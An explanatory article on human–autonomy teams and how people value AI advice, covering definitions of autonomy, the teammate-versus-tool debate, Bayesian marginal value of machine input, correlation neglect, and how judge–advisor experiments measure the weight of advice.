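# How people value machine input in human–autonomy teams

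## What a human–autonomy team is, and the role of an AI aid in it

A **human–autonomy team** is one or more people and at least one partly autonomous machine working towards a shared goal. The machine may be a drone that flies beside a crewed aircraft, a software agent that coordinates with intensive-care staff, or a classifier that tells a doctor which patients are likely to return to hospital. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, borrowed the idea from the psychology of human teams, and they still disagree about how well it fits machines.

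In many of these arrangements, a machine makes a recommendation and a person makes the decision. The machine is called an *AI aid*, and whatever it contributes to the decision, such as a label, a probability, an estimate or a passage of text, is called *machine input*. In some places, doctors, judges and border officers use such aids. An aid's benefit depends partly on its accuracy and partly on what the person does with its output. People reject some correct recommendations and accept some wrong ones, so testing the machine alone cannot show whether it will improve decisions.

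### How much autonomy the definition requires

Later papers commonly cite a definition from a 2022 review of 76 empirical studies by Tom O'Neill, an organisational psychologist at the University of Calgary, and his colleagues. In *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*, O'Neill gives the criteria they used to include studies. Two or more members had to work interdependently towards a common goal, at least one of them had to be an autonomous agent, and that agent had to have its own role and a "degree of agency". The criteria were meant to distinguish such teams from ordinary automation, because other writers had been confusing the two. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee report on research needs written with military operations in mind, similarly requires an AI system on a team to be capable of interdependence and to have "a degree of autonomy" in carrying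 out its part.

The degree of automation is usually measured on a ten-step scale that the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, a paper on trust in autonomous systems, gives the wording of the scale's two ends. An experiment, *Teammates Instead of Tools*, makes the steps between them easier to understand. In it, one person monitored four software agents that detected objects and, at most settings, labelled them as friendly, neutral or enemy.

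| Level | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (manual) | Offers no help with the decision | Decides alone |
| 4 (advice) | Suggests one answer | Reviews the suggestion and decides |
| 5 (consent) | Marks an answer and acts on it if the person approves | Confirms or changes the answer |
| 7 (veto) | Chooses an answer and acts on it | Can review the choice and change it |
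| 10 | Chooses, acts, and determines whether to inform anyone | Nothing |

An AI aid belongs at level 4, or at level 5 if the person's approval is a real decision. *Full autonomy* means that the machine's output becomes the decision, with no person deciding the case. Level 10 is its pure form, but level 7 is equivalent whenever nobody checks the output.

Researchers differ on where a team begins on this scale. In *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023) take O'Neill's review to require a machine with "high agency". In their survey *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) likewise rate the autonomy in human–autonomy teams as high. By that standard, a system that only gives advice would hardly qualify. O'Neill himself requires only some agency, and he adds that researchers still need to find out whether this is enough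 for people to treat the agent as a teammate.

The looser reading is better for AI aids because, as the National Academies committee holds, autonomy always raises two questions: "autonomy from whom, and autonomy to do what". Space hardware that puts itself into safe mode when it detects a fault is highly autonomous in that one action, whatever else people control. Similarly, an AI aid can form its recommendation without human guidance and have no authority over the decision. Berretta and colleagues make a related criticism that the ten-step scale is too coarse for complex human–machine interactions.

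O'Neill reports that higher levels of autonomy tended to bring better outcomes, but that human–autonomy teams tended to perform worse than teams made up only of people. Both findings came from laboratory research in which newly assembled student teams did simulated tasks with little at stake. A later review, *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, finds no uniform benefit or harm from more autonomy. Results depend on how the person and the machine share control and on whether the person can stay aware of what is going on.

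### Teammate or tool

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of work on human–AI collaboration, traces to the 1960s the question of whether an AI aid is a member of the team or part of its equipment. J. C. R. Licklider imagined a symbiosis in which the computer would take part in decisions as a colleague, while Douglas Engelbart wanted tools that extended the human intellect and stayed under human control.

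Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, is the best-known advocate today of treating AI as a tool. He argues that a name creates expectations. "Teammate" sounds appealing, but if designers cannot deliver one, users "will be misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers terms such as "supertool" or "active appliance", which convey that the system will help and make clear whose goals it serves and who is in control. The National Academies committee, which quotes him at length, conceded in 2022 that AI systems fell well short of what an effective teammate must do.

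The committee still uses the word "team" because it defines a team by what its members do for one another. Armed forces have long worked with animals, and when a block of flats collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, the rescue effort combined soldiers, police, search dogs and drones. The dogs did not have to search as people do or share command, so members of a team need not have equal ability or authority. The committee also argues that the more capable a machine becomes, the more coordination it needs with the people around it, and the team metaphor helps designers focus on that coordination.

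Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, give what may be the best illustration of a machine as a teammate. A pilot trusts an autopilot with his life without worrying, and sets its heading much as he would choose a floor in a lift. The same pilot would probably recoil if asked to fly a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of his human wingman. He can verify what the autopilot does, but he has to believe that the drone will come to his aid when he needs it, which is something people normally believe about a comrade.

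Another reply to Shneiderman does not depend on how anyone feels about the machine. Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues (2023) argue in *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* that the critics confuse a user's perceptions with the results of the interaction. People say "please" to software they regard as an object, and a person and a program might together produce something that no one could split into separate contributions, even if the person thinks of the program as a tool.

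The wingman example is a good argument for calling a machine wingman a teammate, but most AI aids are better described as tools, even by the committee's own test. The committee does not count people as a team if they each report separately to a superior officer and receive separate orders. An aid that issues a label, gets no response and moves on to the next case is in the same position. Narayanan and Feigh, in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, call the word "team" "dubious" because in most studies the person and the AI have the same role and information, whereas members of a team bring different ones.

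The dispute matters in practice because a study's label does not show what kind of team the researchers studied. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers into five types of team, only one of which they call "AI Assistant". That type included both a person who worked with face recognition to control entry to a building and two people who took aerial reconnaissance photographs with an AI. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, read 86 papers in full. Of the 27 that concerned one person and one AI, 14 used the vocabulary of teams or collaboration. Only 20 of the 86 specified who could see the AI's output, which is a serious omission because a recommendation cannot influence someone who never received it. The sample was purposive, so these proportions do not describe the whole field, but they are reason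 enough to check how the people and AI worked together before applying a study's result elsewhere.

### One round of an advised decision

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, describe AI-advised decision making as a cycle of four steps. A case arrives. The machine recommends an action, which may be wrong. The person considers the recommendation and decides. She then receives an outcome that depends on her action, the best available action, and the resources used, such as her time.

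Cohen and colleagues give the example of an airport checkpoint, where a traveller presents a passport, a face recognition system reports a match or a mismatch, and an officer approves or overrules the result. Feedback on the outcome is the step most likely to fail here. An officer who lets an impostor through may never find out, and without feedback she has little chance of learning which faces the system gets wrong.

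Bansal and colleagues built a game around that kind of learning. Online workers inspected boxes on an imaginary assembly line with the help of an assistant named Marvin, whose verdict, defective or not defective, was right 80% of the time. A player who accepted the verdict gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. She could instead have the true answer computed, which earned nothing and cost nothing. Accepting every verdict brings in, on average,

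0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per box,

which is no better than ignoring Marvin altogether. But Marvin's errors followed a pattern. They might, for instance, fall on all the boxes that were both blue and square. A player who worked this out could compute the blue squares and accept the rest, and would then average 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per box.

Halfway through the 150 boxes, the researchers switched some players to a more accurate version of Marvin, which was right 85% of the time. If the new version erred on boxes where players had learned to trust the old one, they did worse than players who kept the old version.

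### What changes under full autonomy

Full autonomy takes the person's decision out of the cycle, which affects what information the decision is based on, the chance of stopping an error, and who is responsible for the result. Other arrangements keep people involved in different ways, such as deferral, where a rule assigns each case to either the machine or a person, and independent votes.

With an AI aid, the decision can draw on what both the human and the machine know. Marvin had data on features of the boxes that players could not see, and a doctor may have learned things from a patient that are not in any record. Under full autonomy, the decision uses only the machine's data. That may be enough for routine cases, but Cohen and colleagues cite US Airways Flight 1549, which lost both engines after hitting a flock of geese. The pilots relied as little as possible on the cockpit's decision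 support, landed manually on the Hudson River, and saved all 155 people aboard.

An aid's error does harm only if a person accepts it. Under a veto rule, the error takes effect unless a person steps in. American personnel, for example, failed to veto automated engagements by the Patriot missile system that killed British and American pilots. According to a NATO working group whose conclusions the National Academies committee reports, a person needs five things for meaningful control: she must be free to choose, be able to change the system's behaviour, have time to do so, understand the situation, and be able to predict what the system will do. Under full autonomy, nobody can stop an individual error, and people can only switch off the system once they have noticed that something is wrong.

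The committee notes general agreement that a human should be in charge, in part because people are legally and morally accountable for what they do. When a person works with an AI aid, that person is the obvious one to hold responsible. With full autonomy, the question of responsibility moves to whoever built, bought or deployed the system. American policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this can mean judgement about when and where to employ a weapon, without control in real time. Cohen and colleagues also cite an argument that human supervision is vital even where it hardly improves performance. If so, some people work with an AI aid mainly to answer for the result, and comparing accuracy cannot show whether they should be there.

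### Worth, weight and price

The claim that people "value" machine input is ambiguous, because it could refer to the input's worth, weight or price. Suppose a woman drives to work by the same road twenty days a month, with a navigation app running. On eighteen of those days the app recommends her usual road. On the other two the road is blocked, and the app recommends a detour that would save her twenty minutes each time. The *worth* of the app's input is how much it would improve her decisions if she used it as well as possible, which comes to forty minutes a month. *Weight* is how far her decisions actually move towards the input. She trusts her own knowledge of the road, so she takes only one of the two detours and saves twenty minutes. *Price* is what she will give up, in money or effort, to obtain the input. She pays six pounds a month, mostly because she likes to see her arrival time.

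Her neighbour might follow every detour but refuse to pay anything. In Marvin's game, a player who accepts every verdict gives the verdicts full weight but earns nothing from them, although they would be worth 3.2 cents per box to someone who knew the pattern of errors. How closely people follow a machine and how much they will pay for it therefore do not measure how much it could help them.

Suppose a person answers many yes/no questions, where yes and no are equally likely to be correct. She is right 70% of the time on her own, and her AI aid is right 80% of the time. Their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. This is a simplification, since real people and machines often make mistakes on the same hard cases. She can see the aid's answer, but she makes the final decision. Eventually she reaches a question to which she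 would answer yes and the aid answers no.

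## What a machine input is worth to a person who has information of their own

When the person would answer yes and her aid answers no, the better answer depends on how strongly each opinion counts as evidence. Statisticians measure this with a *likelihood ratio*: how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if one answer is true than if the other is. Suppose she is equally accurate whichever answer is correct. She then says yes to 70% of the questions whose answer is yes and to 30% of those whose answer is no, so her yes has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3 = 7/3 in favour of yes. The aid's no has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4 in favour of no. Since both answers were equally likely at the start and the errors are independent, the odds on yes are

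(7/3) ÷ 4 = 7/12,

which is a probability of 7/19, or about 37%. She should answer no.

The same calculation applies to every other disagreement, because she knows only that she is right 70% of the time and the aid 80%. In a hundred questions they disagree on 38, of which the aid gets 24 right and she gets 14. On the other 62 they give the same answer. She therefore does best by always giving the aid's answer, which makes her right 80% of the time, the same as the aid alone. Her opinion is still informative. When the two agree, their answer is right about 90% of the time (28/31), and when they disagree, the aid is right only 63% of the time. That would help her choose which questions to look into further, but it never changes the answer she should give now.

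### Value and marginal value

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, put this reasoning into a general form. Let H be the person's information and A the machine input, and let every decision carry a loss that depends on the truth. The value of a signal S is the amount by which it would reduce the expected loss if someone used it as well as possible:

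v(S) = (expected loss of the best fixed decision) − (expected loss of the best decision rule that uses S).

This is the formal version of worth. It can't be negative, since anyone can ignore a signal. The **marginal value** of the machine input is what it adds to the information the person already has:

v(A|H) = v(A,H) − v(H).

In the running example, each wrong answer counts as a loss of 1. Guessing loses 0.5 per question on average, her answers lose 0.3 and the aid's lose 0.2, so v(H) = 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and v(A) = 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Her answer and the aid's together are worth no more than the aid's alone, so v(A,H) = 0.3 and v(A|H) = 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The aid can therefore give her ten more correct answers in every hundred. If each correct answer earned her a pound, the aid would be worth at most ten pence a question to her. Her answer adds nothing for someone who already has the aid's, so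 v(H|A) = 0.

A signal has value only if it can change a decision. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an umbrella, in which being caught in the rain without one is a loss of 100 and carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 50, so it makes sense to take the umbrella when the chance of rain is above one third. Suppose the usual chance is 20%, and a forecast moves it to either 10% or 30%. The forecast is accurate and carries information about the weather, but the person leaves the umbrella at home either way, so the forecast's value is zero.

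### Knowing when one is right

The person in the running example contributes nothing because her opinion is equally reliable on every question. Few people are like that. Suppose instead that she feels sure on half of the questions and is right on 90% of those, while on the rest she is only guessing and is right 50% of the time. Her overall accuracy is still 70%. But when she feels sure, her answer now has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9, which beats the aid's 4, and when she is guessing it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should count for nothing. If the aid is right on 80% of both halves, she should follow herself when she is sure and the aid otherwise, which gives

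0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 80% = 85%.

The five extra points come entirely from her knowing which questions she is good at, since neither she nor the aid has become more accurate. A person can improve on a more accurate machine's results only by knowing something about the particular case that makes her answer more likely to be right than the machine's. A belief that her judgement is generally good, even if true, doesn't justify overruling an aid with a better record.

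*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models yes/no decisions based on evidence that varies in strength by degrees, as real evidence usually does. The person and the machine each have a "capability" τ, which measures how informative their evidence is, and each is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Accuracies of 70% and 80% correspond to capabilities of about 0.55 and 1.42. If the two bodies of evidence are independent, their capabilities add up to 1.97, which gives an accuracy of 84%. The person can reach 84% only if she sees how strong the machine's evidence is in each case and knows how strong her own is. If both report only a yes or a no, she can reach only 80%, the accuracy of the better of the two alone.

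### Why a more accurate machine can add less

The aid's accuracy may also differ between the questions she feels sure about and those she guesses on. The following table pairs her with five machines. She is still right on 90% of the first half and 50% of the second, and the machines' errors are independent of hers within each half.

| Machine's accuracy where she is sure | Where she is guessing | Machine overall | Best combination | Gain over her 70% |
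|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 85% | 15 points |
| 90% | 70% | 80% | 80% | 10 points |
| 70% | 90% | 80% | 90% | 20 points |
| 94% | 70% | 82% | 82% | 12 points |
| 60% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 20 points |

The machine with the highest overall accuracy, 82%, adds 12 points, and the one with the lowest adds 20. A benchmark that tests machines alone would therefore rank them in the wrong order for her. That ranking would be right for someone who planned to use a machine in her place, or for someone with no information of their own.

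The idea is older than the current models. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) considered a person who either accepts the AI's recommendation or solves the task herself, and argued that developers should train the AI for the team's performance. In experiments on real, high-stakes datasets, the most accurate model did not always give the best expected result for the team.

Marginal value can also be larger than the value of the machine input alone. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI use different evidence, and each detects 70% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one alone raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, which is too low to justify a risky treatment, but flags from both raise it to 83.1%. The AI's signal is therefore nearly worthless alone but valuable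 when combined with the doctor's. Marginal value can also be close to zero. An AI that reads the same X-ray as an experienced radiologist may add almost nothing for her, even if it is very useful to a novice. Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio v(A|H)/v(A) can take any value from zero upwards, so we can't infer anything about the size of the marginal value from the machine's value alone.

Marginal value therefore has to be measured, and Guo and colleagues show how to estimate it from records of past decisions. They fit one statistical model that predicts the truth from the person's decisions alone, and another that also uses the machine input. For each case they find the action with the highest expected payoff under each model, and the average difference in payoff is the estimate. The method assumes that any information people use will eventually show up in how their decisions vary.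 On records from the running example, it would give ten points for the aid and none for the person. But if she had the sense of sureness described above and the records contained only yes and no, the method would miss the five points she could add. Researchers who want to know what people contribute should therefore record confidence as well. In a crowdsourced experiment, Guo and colleagues found that an AI improved people's decisions more when it had more of the information they lacked. This result wasn't guaranteed, because marginal value is only an upper limit on what people gain.

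### Counting the same evidence twice

So far the person's evidence and the machine's have been independent, but often they overlap. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having an infection, and then sees a positive test with a likelihood ratio of 4. Her odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%. An AI aid that has seen only the same test also reports an 80% chance of infection. She has learned nothing new from the report, so she should stay at 80%. If she treats it as independent confirmation, she multiplies her odds by 4 again and reaches 16:1, or 94%.

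**Correlation neglect** means treating two sources as independent although they share evidence, and so counting the shared part twice. The economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann demonstrated it in experiments on how people combine information from several sources, and researchers have since reported it in radiologists working with AI predictions.

In the example so far, the mistake makes her overconfident, but her best guess is still infection. With more evidence, it can change her decision. Suppose she has also examined the patient and her findings have a likelihood ratio of 6 against infection. Her odds are then 4/6, a belief of 40%, and she rightly leans towards no infection. The aid, which uses only the test result, still gives 80%. If she treats this as new evidence, her odds become 16/6 and her belief 73%, so she switches to the answer that is less likely to be correct. She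 would have been better off without the aid, even though its output accurately reflected the test.

### Marginal value minus a behavioural penalty

Amin and colleagues prove that, for losses such as squared error,

benefit of the AI = marginal value − behavioural penalty.

The penalty is the average distance between the decision the person makes and the one she would make if she used both sources perfectly. Her benefit from the AI is the marginal value minus this penalty, so when the penalty is larger, the AI makes her decisions worse. If she ignores a useful AI, she loses the whole marginal value and her benefit is zero. The paper also models how the marginal value and the penalty change as the AI improves.

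In the model, a person and an AI each estimate an unknown number. There is a large stock of small independent clues, which the paper calls cues, and each averages the ones it has. The precision of an estimate, τ, is the inverse of its variance and is proportional to the number of cues behind it. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has, so λ = 0.67 means the person has two thirds of them.

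A perfect user would remove the old part. The AI's estimate is a mixture of λ parts of her own estimate and 1 − λ parts of a new, independent one, whose precision is

(1 − λ)² / (1/τ_A − λ²/τ_H),

where τ_A is the AI's precision and τ_H is hers. For such a person a better AI always helps and more overlap always reduces its marginal value. Correlation neglect is different. The person averages the AI's estimate with her own as if they were independent, giving each a weight in proportion to its precision, and also gives some weight to what she believed at the outset, with precision τ₀. Her expected squared error is then

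1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

She thinks her error is 1/T. The other term is the cost of the overlap.

Amin and colleagues plot a case with λ = 0.67 and τ₀ = τ_H = 1, in which the person alone has an expected error of 0.5. Their formulas give these values for three AIs:

| AI's precision | Marginal value | Behavioural penalty | Error of person with AI | Error of AI alone | Smallest error |
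|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.511 | 0.769 | Person alone |
| 1.0 | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.482 | 0.500 | Person with AI |
| 1.3 | 0.073 | 0.036 | 0.463 | 0.435 | AI alone |

The penalty grows with the marginal value because there is more shared evidence for the person to count twice. In the last row, the AI still improves her accuracy, but the AI alone would be more accurate than she is with its help. If she had used it perfectly, her error would have been 0.427, slightly less than the AI's own.

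How this progression looks depends on the overlap. When it is below one half, even a weak AI helps, and the person with the AI does best until the AI becomes strong enough to do better alone. With λ = 0.45 and the other numbers unchanged, that happens at a precision of about 1.55. At intermediate overlap, as in the table, a weak AI does harm, and it would be better not to show it to her. The AI starts to help at 0.68 and overtakes the pair at 1.10, so there is only a narrow range in which working together is best. Beyond an overlap of

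½ + τ_H / (2(τ₀ + τ_H)),

which is 0.75 here, that range disappears. The person should decide alone while she is more accurate than the AI, and the AI should decide alone once it is more accurate than she is.

### Does automation win in the end?

In all three patterns, the AI eventually performs better alone than with a person. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. This follows from their proposition but depends on an easily missed assumption.

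The proposition keeps the overlap fixed while the AI's precision grows. If two thirds of the AI's cues are always ones the person has, and the AI keeps acquiring cues, it must eventually acquire nearly all of hers. Let r be the share of *her* cues that the AI also has, which equals λτ_A/τ_H. The condition for the AI alone to beat the advised person can then be rearranged as

r > ½ × (1 + τ_H / (τ₀ + τ_A)).

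The right-hand side is always greater than one half, so an AI that can access half or less of the person's evidence never does better alone than she does with its help, however much other evidence it gathers. The paper allows for such limits by separating cues that an AI can access, such as historical records and test results, from those it cannot, such as some physical observations made on the spot. If most of what a doctor knows about a patient comes from the examination and never reaches the record, this model gives no reason to expect the AI to do better alone than she does with its help, even if she always double-counts the rest. New sensors could change that by giving the AI access to more of her evidence.

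This answer to the inevitability claim has a weakness too, because it assumes she gives the AI's evidence its full weight. Kong and colleagues, who also wrote the earlier paper, add a trust parameter β that multiplies the weight of the AI's evidence, where 1 means no discount. They estimated β from ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 workers answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. AI help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, yet β was 0.285, so the workers gave the AI's evidence little more than a quarter of the weight it deserved.

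With a discount that heavy, the AI can win without sharing any of the person's evidence. In the yes/no model, when the worker ignores overlap, the AI alone is more accurate than the advised worker if

τ_A × (1 − 2β(1 − r)) > τ_H.

With β = 0.285 and no shared evidence, an AI that is more than about 2.3 times as capable as the person will be right more often alone than the person will be when using it. The aid in the running example is about 2.6 times as capable (1.42 against 0.55). A person who discounted it as the ChatBench workers did would be right 79.6% of the time, slightly less often than the aid alone, at 80%. If she gave it full weight, she would be right 84% of the time.

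The claim that automation wins in the end is therefore not always true. It fails when the machine doesn't have access to most of the person's evidence and the person takes its input seriously. The claim is much more plausible for people as they currently behave. On ChatBench, Kong and colleagues found that GPT-4o alone was already more accurate than workers using it, while Llama-3.1-8b was a borderline case. Both models are old and weak by the standards of 2026. When the researchers simulated workers who gave the AI the right weight, accuracy with GPT-4o rose by about 2.6 points, bringing the team closer to the AI's own accuracy, while accuracy with Llama hardly changed. ChatBench uses multiple-choice questions that contain everything needed for an answer, so the machine's access to evidence is about as good there as it will ever be.

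The ChatBench results cast some doubt on the assumption of constant overlap. Amin and colleagues derive it by supposing that an AI draws its cues at random from a fixed pool, so that later generations gain new and redundant cues in the same proportions. But the estimated overlap was lower for GPT-4o than for the weaker Llama, though two models are too few to show a trend. Kong and colleagues allow for such differences, since models with different training data can overlap differently with the same person. If stronger models tend to add what people lack, the AI's advantage grows without it absorbing the person's evidence, and a person who used it well would remain useful for longer.

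Low trust isn't always a mistake. When the AI's evidence overlaps heavily with a person's own, someone who double-counts the shared evidence may be better off discounting the AI's input, because the two errors partly cancel. In Kong and colleagues' model, a more capable AI can lower the accuracy of a worker who ignores the overlap only when λ > 1 − β/2, where λ is the overlap and β is the worker's trust in the AI. The overlap must exceed 0.5 for a worker with full trust, and 0.86 for one with the ChatBench workers' level of trust. Teaching people to trust an aid more, without teaching them what it has already taken into account, could therefore make their decisions worse. Training AI systems to predict what people miss, which both papers recommend, avoids this problem because it reduces the overlap.

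### Advice that stops people from looking further

Amin and colleagues infer that when a person does worse with an AI than she would alone, the cause must be how she uses the AI. That is true if her own information stays the same. But advice usually arrives before a person has finished gathering information, and it can affect how much more she gathers.

*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a fully rational person who receives advice, decides how much more information to gather, and then acts. She weighs the quality of her decision against the effort of finding out more. The paper evaluates only decision quality, since a patient cares whether the treatment was right, not how much effort the doctor saved.

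In their main example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient who may be in one of three states:

| State | Probability | Payoff of treating |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 30% | 1 |
| Treatment would be harmful | 60% | −3 |
| Severe | 10% | 3 |

Not treating always has a value of 0. Without advice, treating everyone would have an average value of −1.2 per patient, so the doctor orders tests. Her decisions then have an average value of 0.364, and the tests take effort equivalent to 0.244. If an AI identifies the severe cases without error, she immediately treats the patients it flags. For the others, the chance that treatment would do harm is two in three, and she sends them home without further tests because the tests no longer seem worth the effort. The average value of her decisions is now 0.1 × 3 = 0.300, which is 17.6% less than before. The loss comes from low-risk patients whom treatment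 would have helped a little, some of whom her tests would have found.

The doctor herself is better off. Her payoff after subtracting effort rises from 0.120 to 0.300, so she would be right to welcome the AI and might well pay for it. The example is artificial, and the 17.6% figure does not indicate how large such losses are in hospitals. But it shows that advice can harm decisions even when the machine is never wrong and the person does not double-count or misunderstand anything.

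This cannot happen in the running example, because there are only two possible states. Chen and colleagues prove that in such cases advice never lowers the expected quality of a rational person's decisions, whatever the payoffs and for a broad class of information costs. Evidence about two states can only make one more likely and the other less so, but when there are three, advice may settle one question, such as whether the case is severe, and leave the person too little reason to investigate another. Harm is rarer when the task is to name the correct category. Under a standard measure of information costs, it cannot occur if all the categories matter equally, or if there are only three. Chen and colleagues' example with four categories, one of them a low-stakes routine class, produces a loss of only about 0.6%.

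Making advice more informative doesn't reliably stop it from harming decisions. Whenever some advice would make decisions worse, Chen and colleagues can construct a series of increasingly informative signals along which decision quality first falls and then rises. It falls because people find the advice convincing enough to stop looking for their own information before the advice can replace what they would have found. Anyone testing an aid in practice should therefore record whether people order fewer tests or check fewer records, as well as what they decide.

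### Choosing the wrong advisor

When people can choose which machine advises them, they need to know roughly how common each answer is to choose well. Suppose one aid detects 95% of faulty parts but passes only 80% of sound ones, while another detects 70% of faulty parts and passes 95% of sound ones. If 10% of parts are faulty, an inspector who follows the first aid is right 81.5% of the time, and one who follows the second is right 92.5% of the time. But an inspector who believes that half the parts are faulty expects 87.5% from the first and 82.5% from the second, so she will choose the less accurate aid before receiving any advice.

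*Beliefs in Decision-Making Cascades* (Seo, Raman and colleagues, 2018) studies people or machines that decide a yes/no question in sequence, each seeing a noisy private signal and the earlier decisions. Each starts with its own belief about how likely each answer is and assumes that the others share it. The last decision can be more accurate when these starting beliefs are wrong than when they are all correct. In a two-member example where one answer has a true probability of 30%, the error rate is lowest when the advisor puts that probability at 38% and the decider puts it at 23%. The advisor's overestimate of the less likely answer complements the decider's underestimate.

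A decider choosing an advisor can judge the candidates only by her own starting belief. Seo and colleagues gave her two options, one with the ideal belief for an advisor and one with the true probabilities. A decider with the ideal belief for her own role always chose the wrong advisor when her signal and the advisor's were equally noisy, but always chose the right one when her signal was clearer. The researchers then used a standard psychological model of how people distort probabilities to study a person choosing between two AI advisors. They found that a person with a noisier signal than the advisor's can choose the AI that knows the true probabilities even when the other would serve her better. They recommend that someone who knows the true probabilities assemble the team.

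In the two-member example, the final decision is wrong 21.9% of the time with the ideal pair of beliefs and 22.1% of the time with two correct beliefs, a difference of only 0.2 percentage points. An ordinary mistake about how common each answer is, like the inspector's, can raise the error rate by much more.

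## How the weight people give to a machine input is measured

The aid in the running example can give the person up to ten more correct answers in every hundred, depending on how much weight she gives its answers. To measure that weight, researchers need to know what she would have decided without the aid. Psychologists usually find out with a *judge–advisor* experiment, a design that Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley introduced in 1995. The participant, who plays the judge, makes a first estimate alone. She then sees an estimate from an advisor, which can be a person or a machine, and gives a final estimate. Researchers treat the difference between her two estimates as the effect of the advice.

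### Weight of advice

For numerical estimates, the usual measure is the *weight of advice*:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a person guesses that a jar holds 100 coins, a machine estimates 160, and the person then settles on 130. She has moved 30 coins out of a possible 60, so the weight she gave the machine's estimate is 30/60 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she kept her first estimate, and 1 means that she adopted the machine's.

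If the machine also estimates 100, the formula divides by zero and researchers have to drop the case. Yet the machine's agreement ought to make her more confident in her estimate. The weight of advice can't capture this because it leaves out how sure she is.

The weight is also hard to interpret when the machine's estimate is close to the person's first estimate. If the machine's estimate is 102 and she moves from 100 to 105, her weight is 5/2 = 2.5. Researchers therefore often discard cases with small gaps and truncate the remaining ratios, setting those below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), for example, reports average weights after dropping cases with gaps of less than five units and truncating the rest.

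Truncation can make random variation look like weight given to advice. For example, a participant might ignore advice but always make a second guess 6 coins above or below his first, with equal probability. If his first guess is 100 and the advice is 110, his ratios are +0.6 and −0.6, which correctly average to zero. Truncation changes the −0.6 to 0, so he appears to give the advice a weight of 0.3. Truncation also gives people who deliberately move away from advice the same score as people who ignore it.

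One alternative is to estimate a single weight from all the cases together. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* does this by choosing the weight that best predicts the final estimates, which in effect counts each case in proportion to the square of its gap. A case with a gap of 60 then counts 900 times as much as one with a gap of 2. If the person moves 30 coins in the first case and 5 in the second, the plain average of her weights is 1.5, while the pooled estimate is 0.50. But the pooled estimate mainly describes what she does when she and the machine are far apart. *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling* (Rebholz, Biella and Hutter, 2024) also criticises the ratio formulas and proposes regression weights instead. A mixed-effects regression can estimate both an overall weight and how much individuals differ from it.

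### What an average weight conceals

Older experiments commonly found an average weight between 0.2 and 0.3, and psychologists concluded that people trust their own opinions too much. But an average of 0.3 can come from very different behaviour. Ten people might each move 30% of the way towards the advice, or seven might ignore it while three adopt it completely. Suppose they all first estimate 100 coins, the advice is 160 and the true number is 130. In the first case everyone ends at 118, an error of 12, while in the second everyone ends at either 100 or 160, an error of 30.

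Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, reanalysed three advice-taking studies. In each, the weight people gave the advice had peaks at 0 (ignoring it), at 1 (adopting it fully) and in between. Cases in which people ignored the advice strongly affected the average weight. Himmelstein and Budescu therefore model advice-taking in two stages. A person first decides whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and then, if she compromises, decides how far to move.

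In one of the studies, participants estimated distances between European capitals, and they gave less weight to advice that was very close to their own estimate or very far from it. The two-stage model showed that when the advice was close, many participants kept their first answer. Their general tendency to favour their own estimates came from the second stage, in how far they moved when they compromised. A single average would have mixed these two behaviours.

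Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, applied the same model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But the studies differed a great deal, and in some, people declined advice more often than they compromised. An average weight from one experiment is therefore a poor predictor of what people will do in another, even if both averages are the same.

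### Switching on yes/no questions

When the aid disagrees with a person on a yes/no question, she either keeps her answer or switches. Each weight is therefore 0 or 1, and the average is her *switching rate*, the share of disagreements in which she changes to the aid's answer. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) describes an experiment that showed participants advice only when it contradicted their first answer. In a pre-study with ten students, nobody had changed an answer that the advice confirmed. Participants in the experiment knew they would see only contradicting advice, so they could infer that the model agreed with them when no advice appeared.

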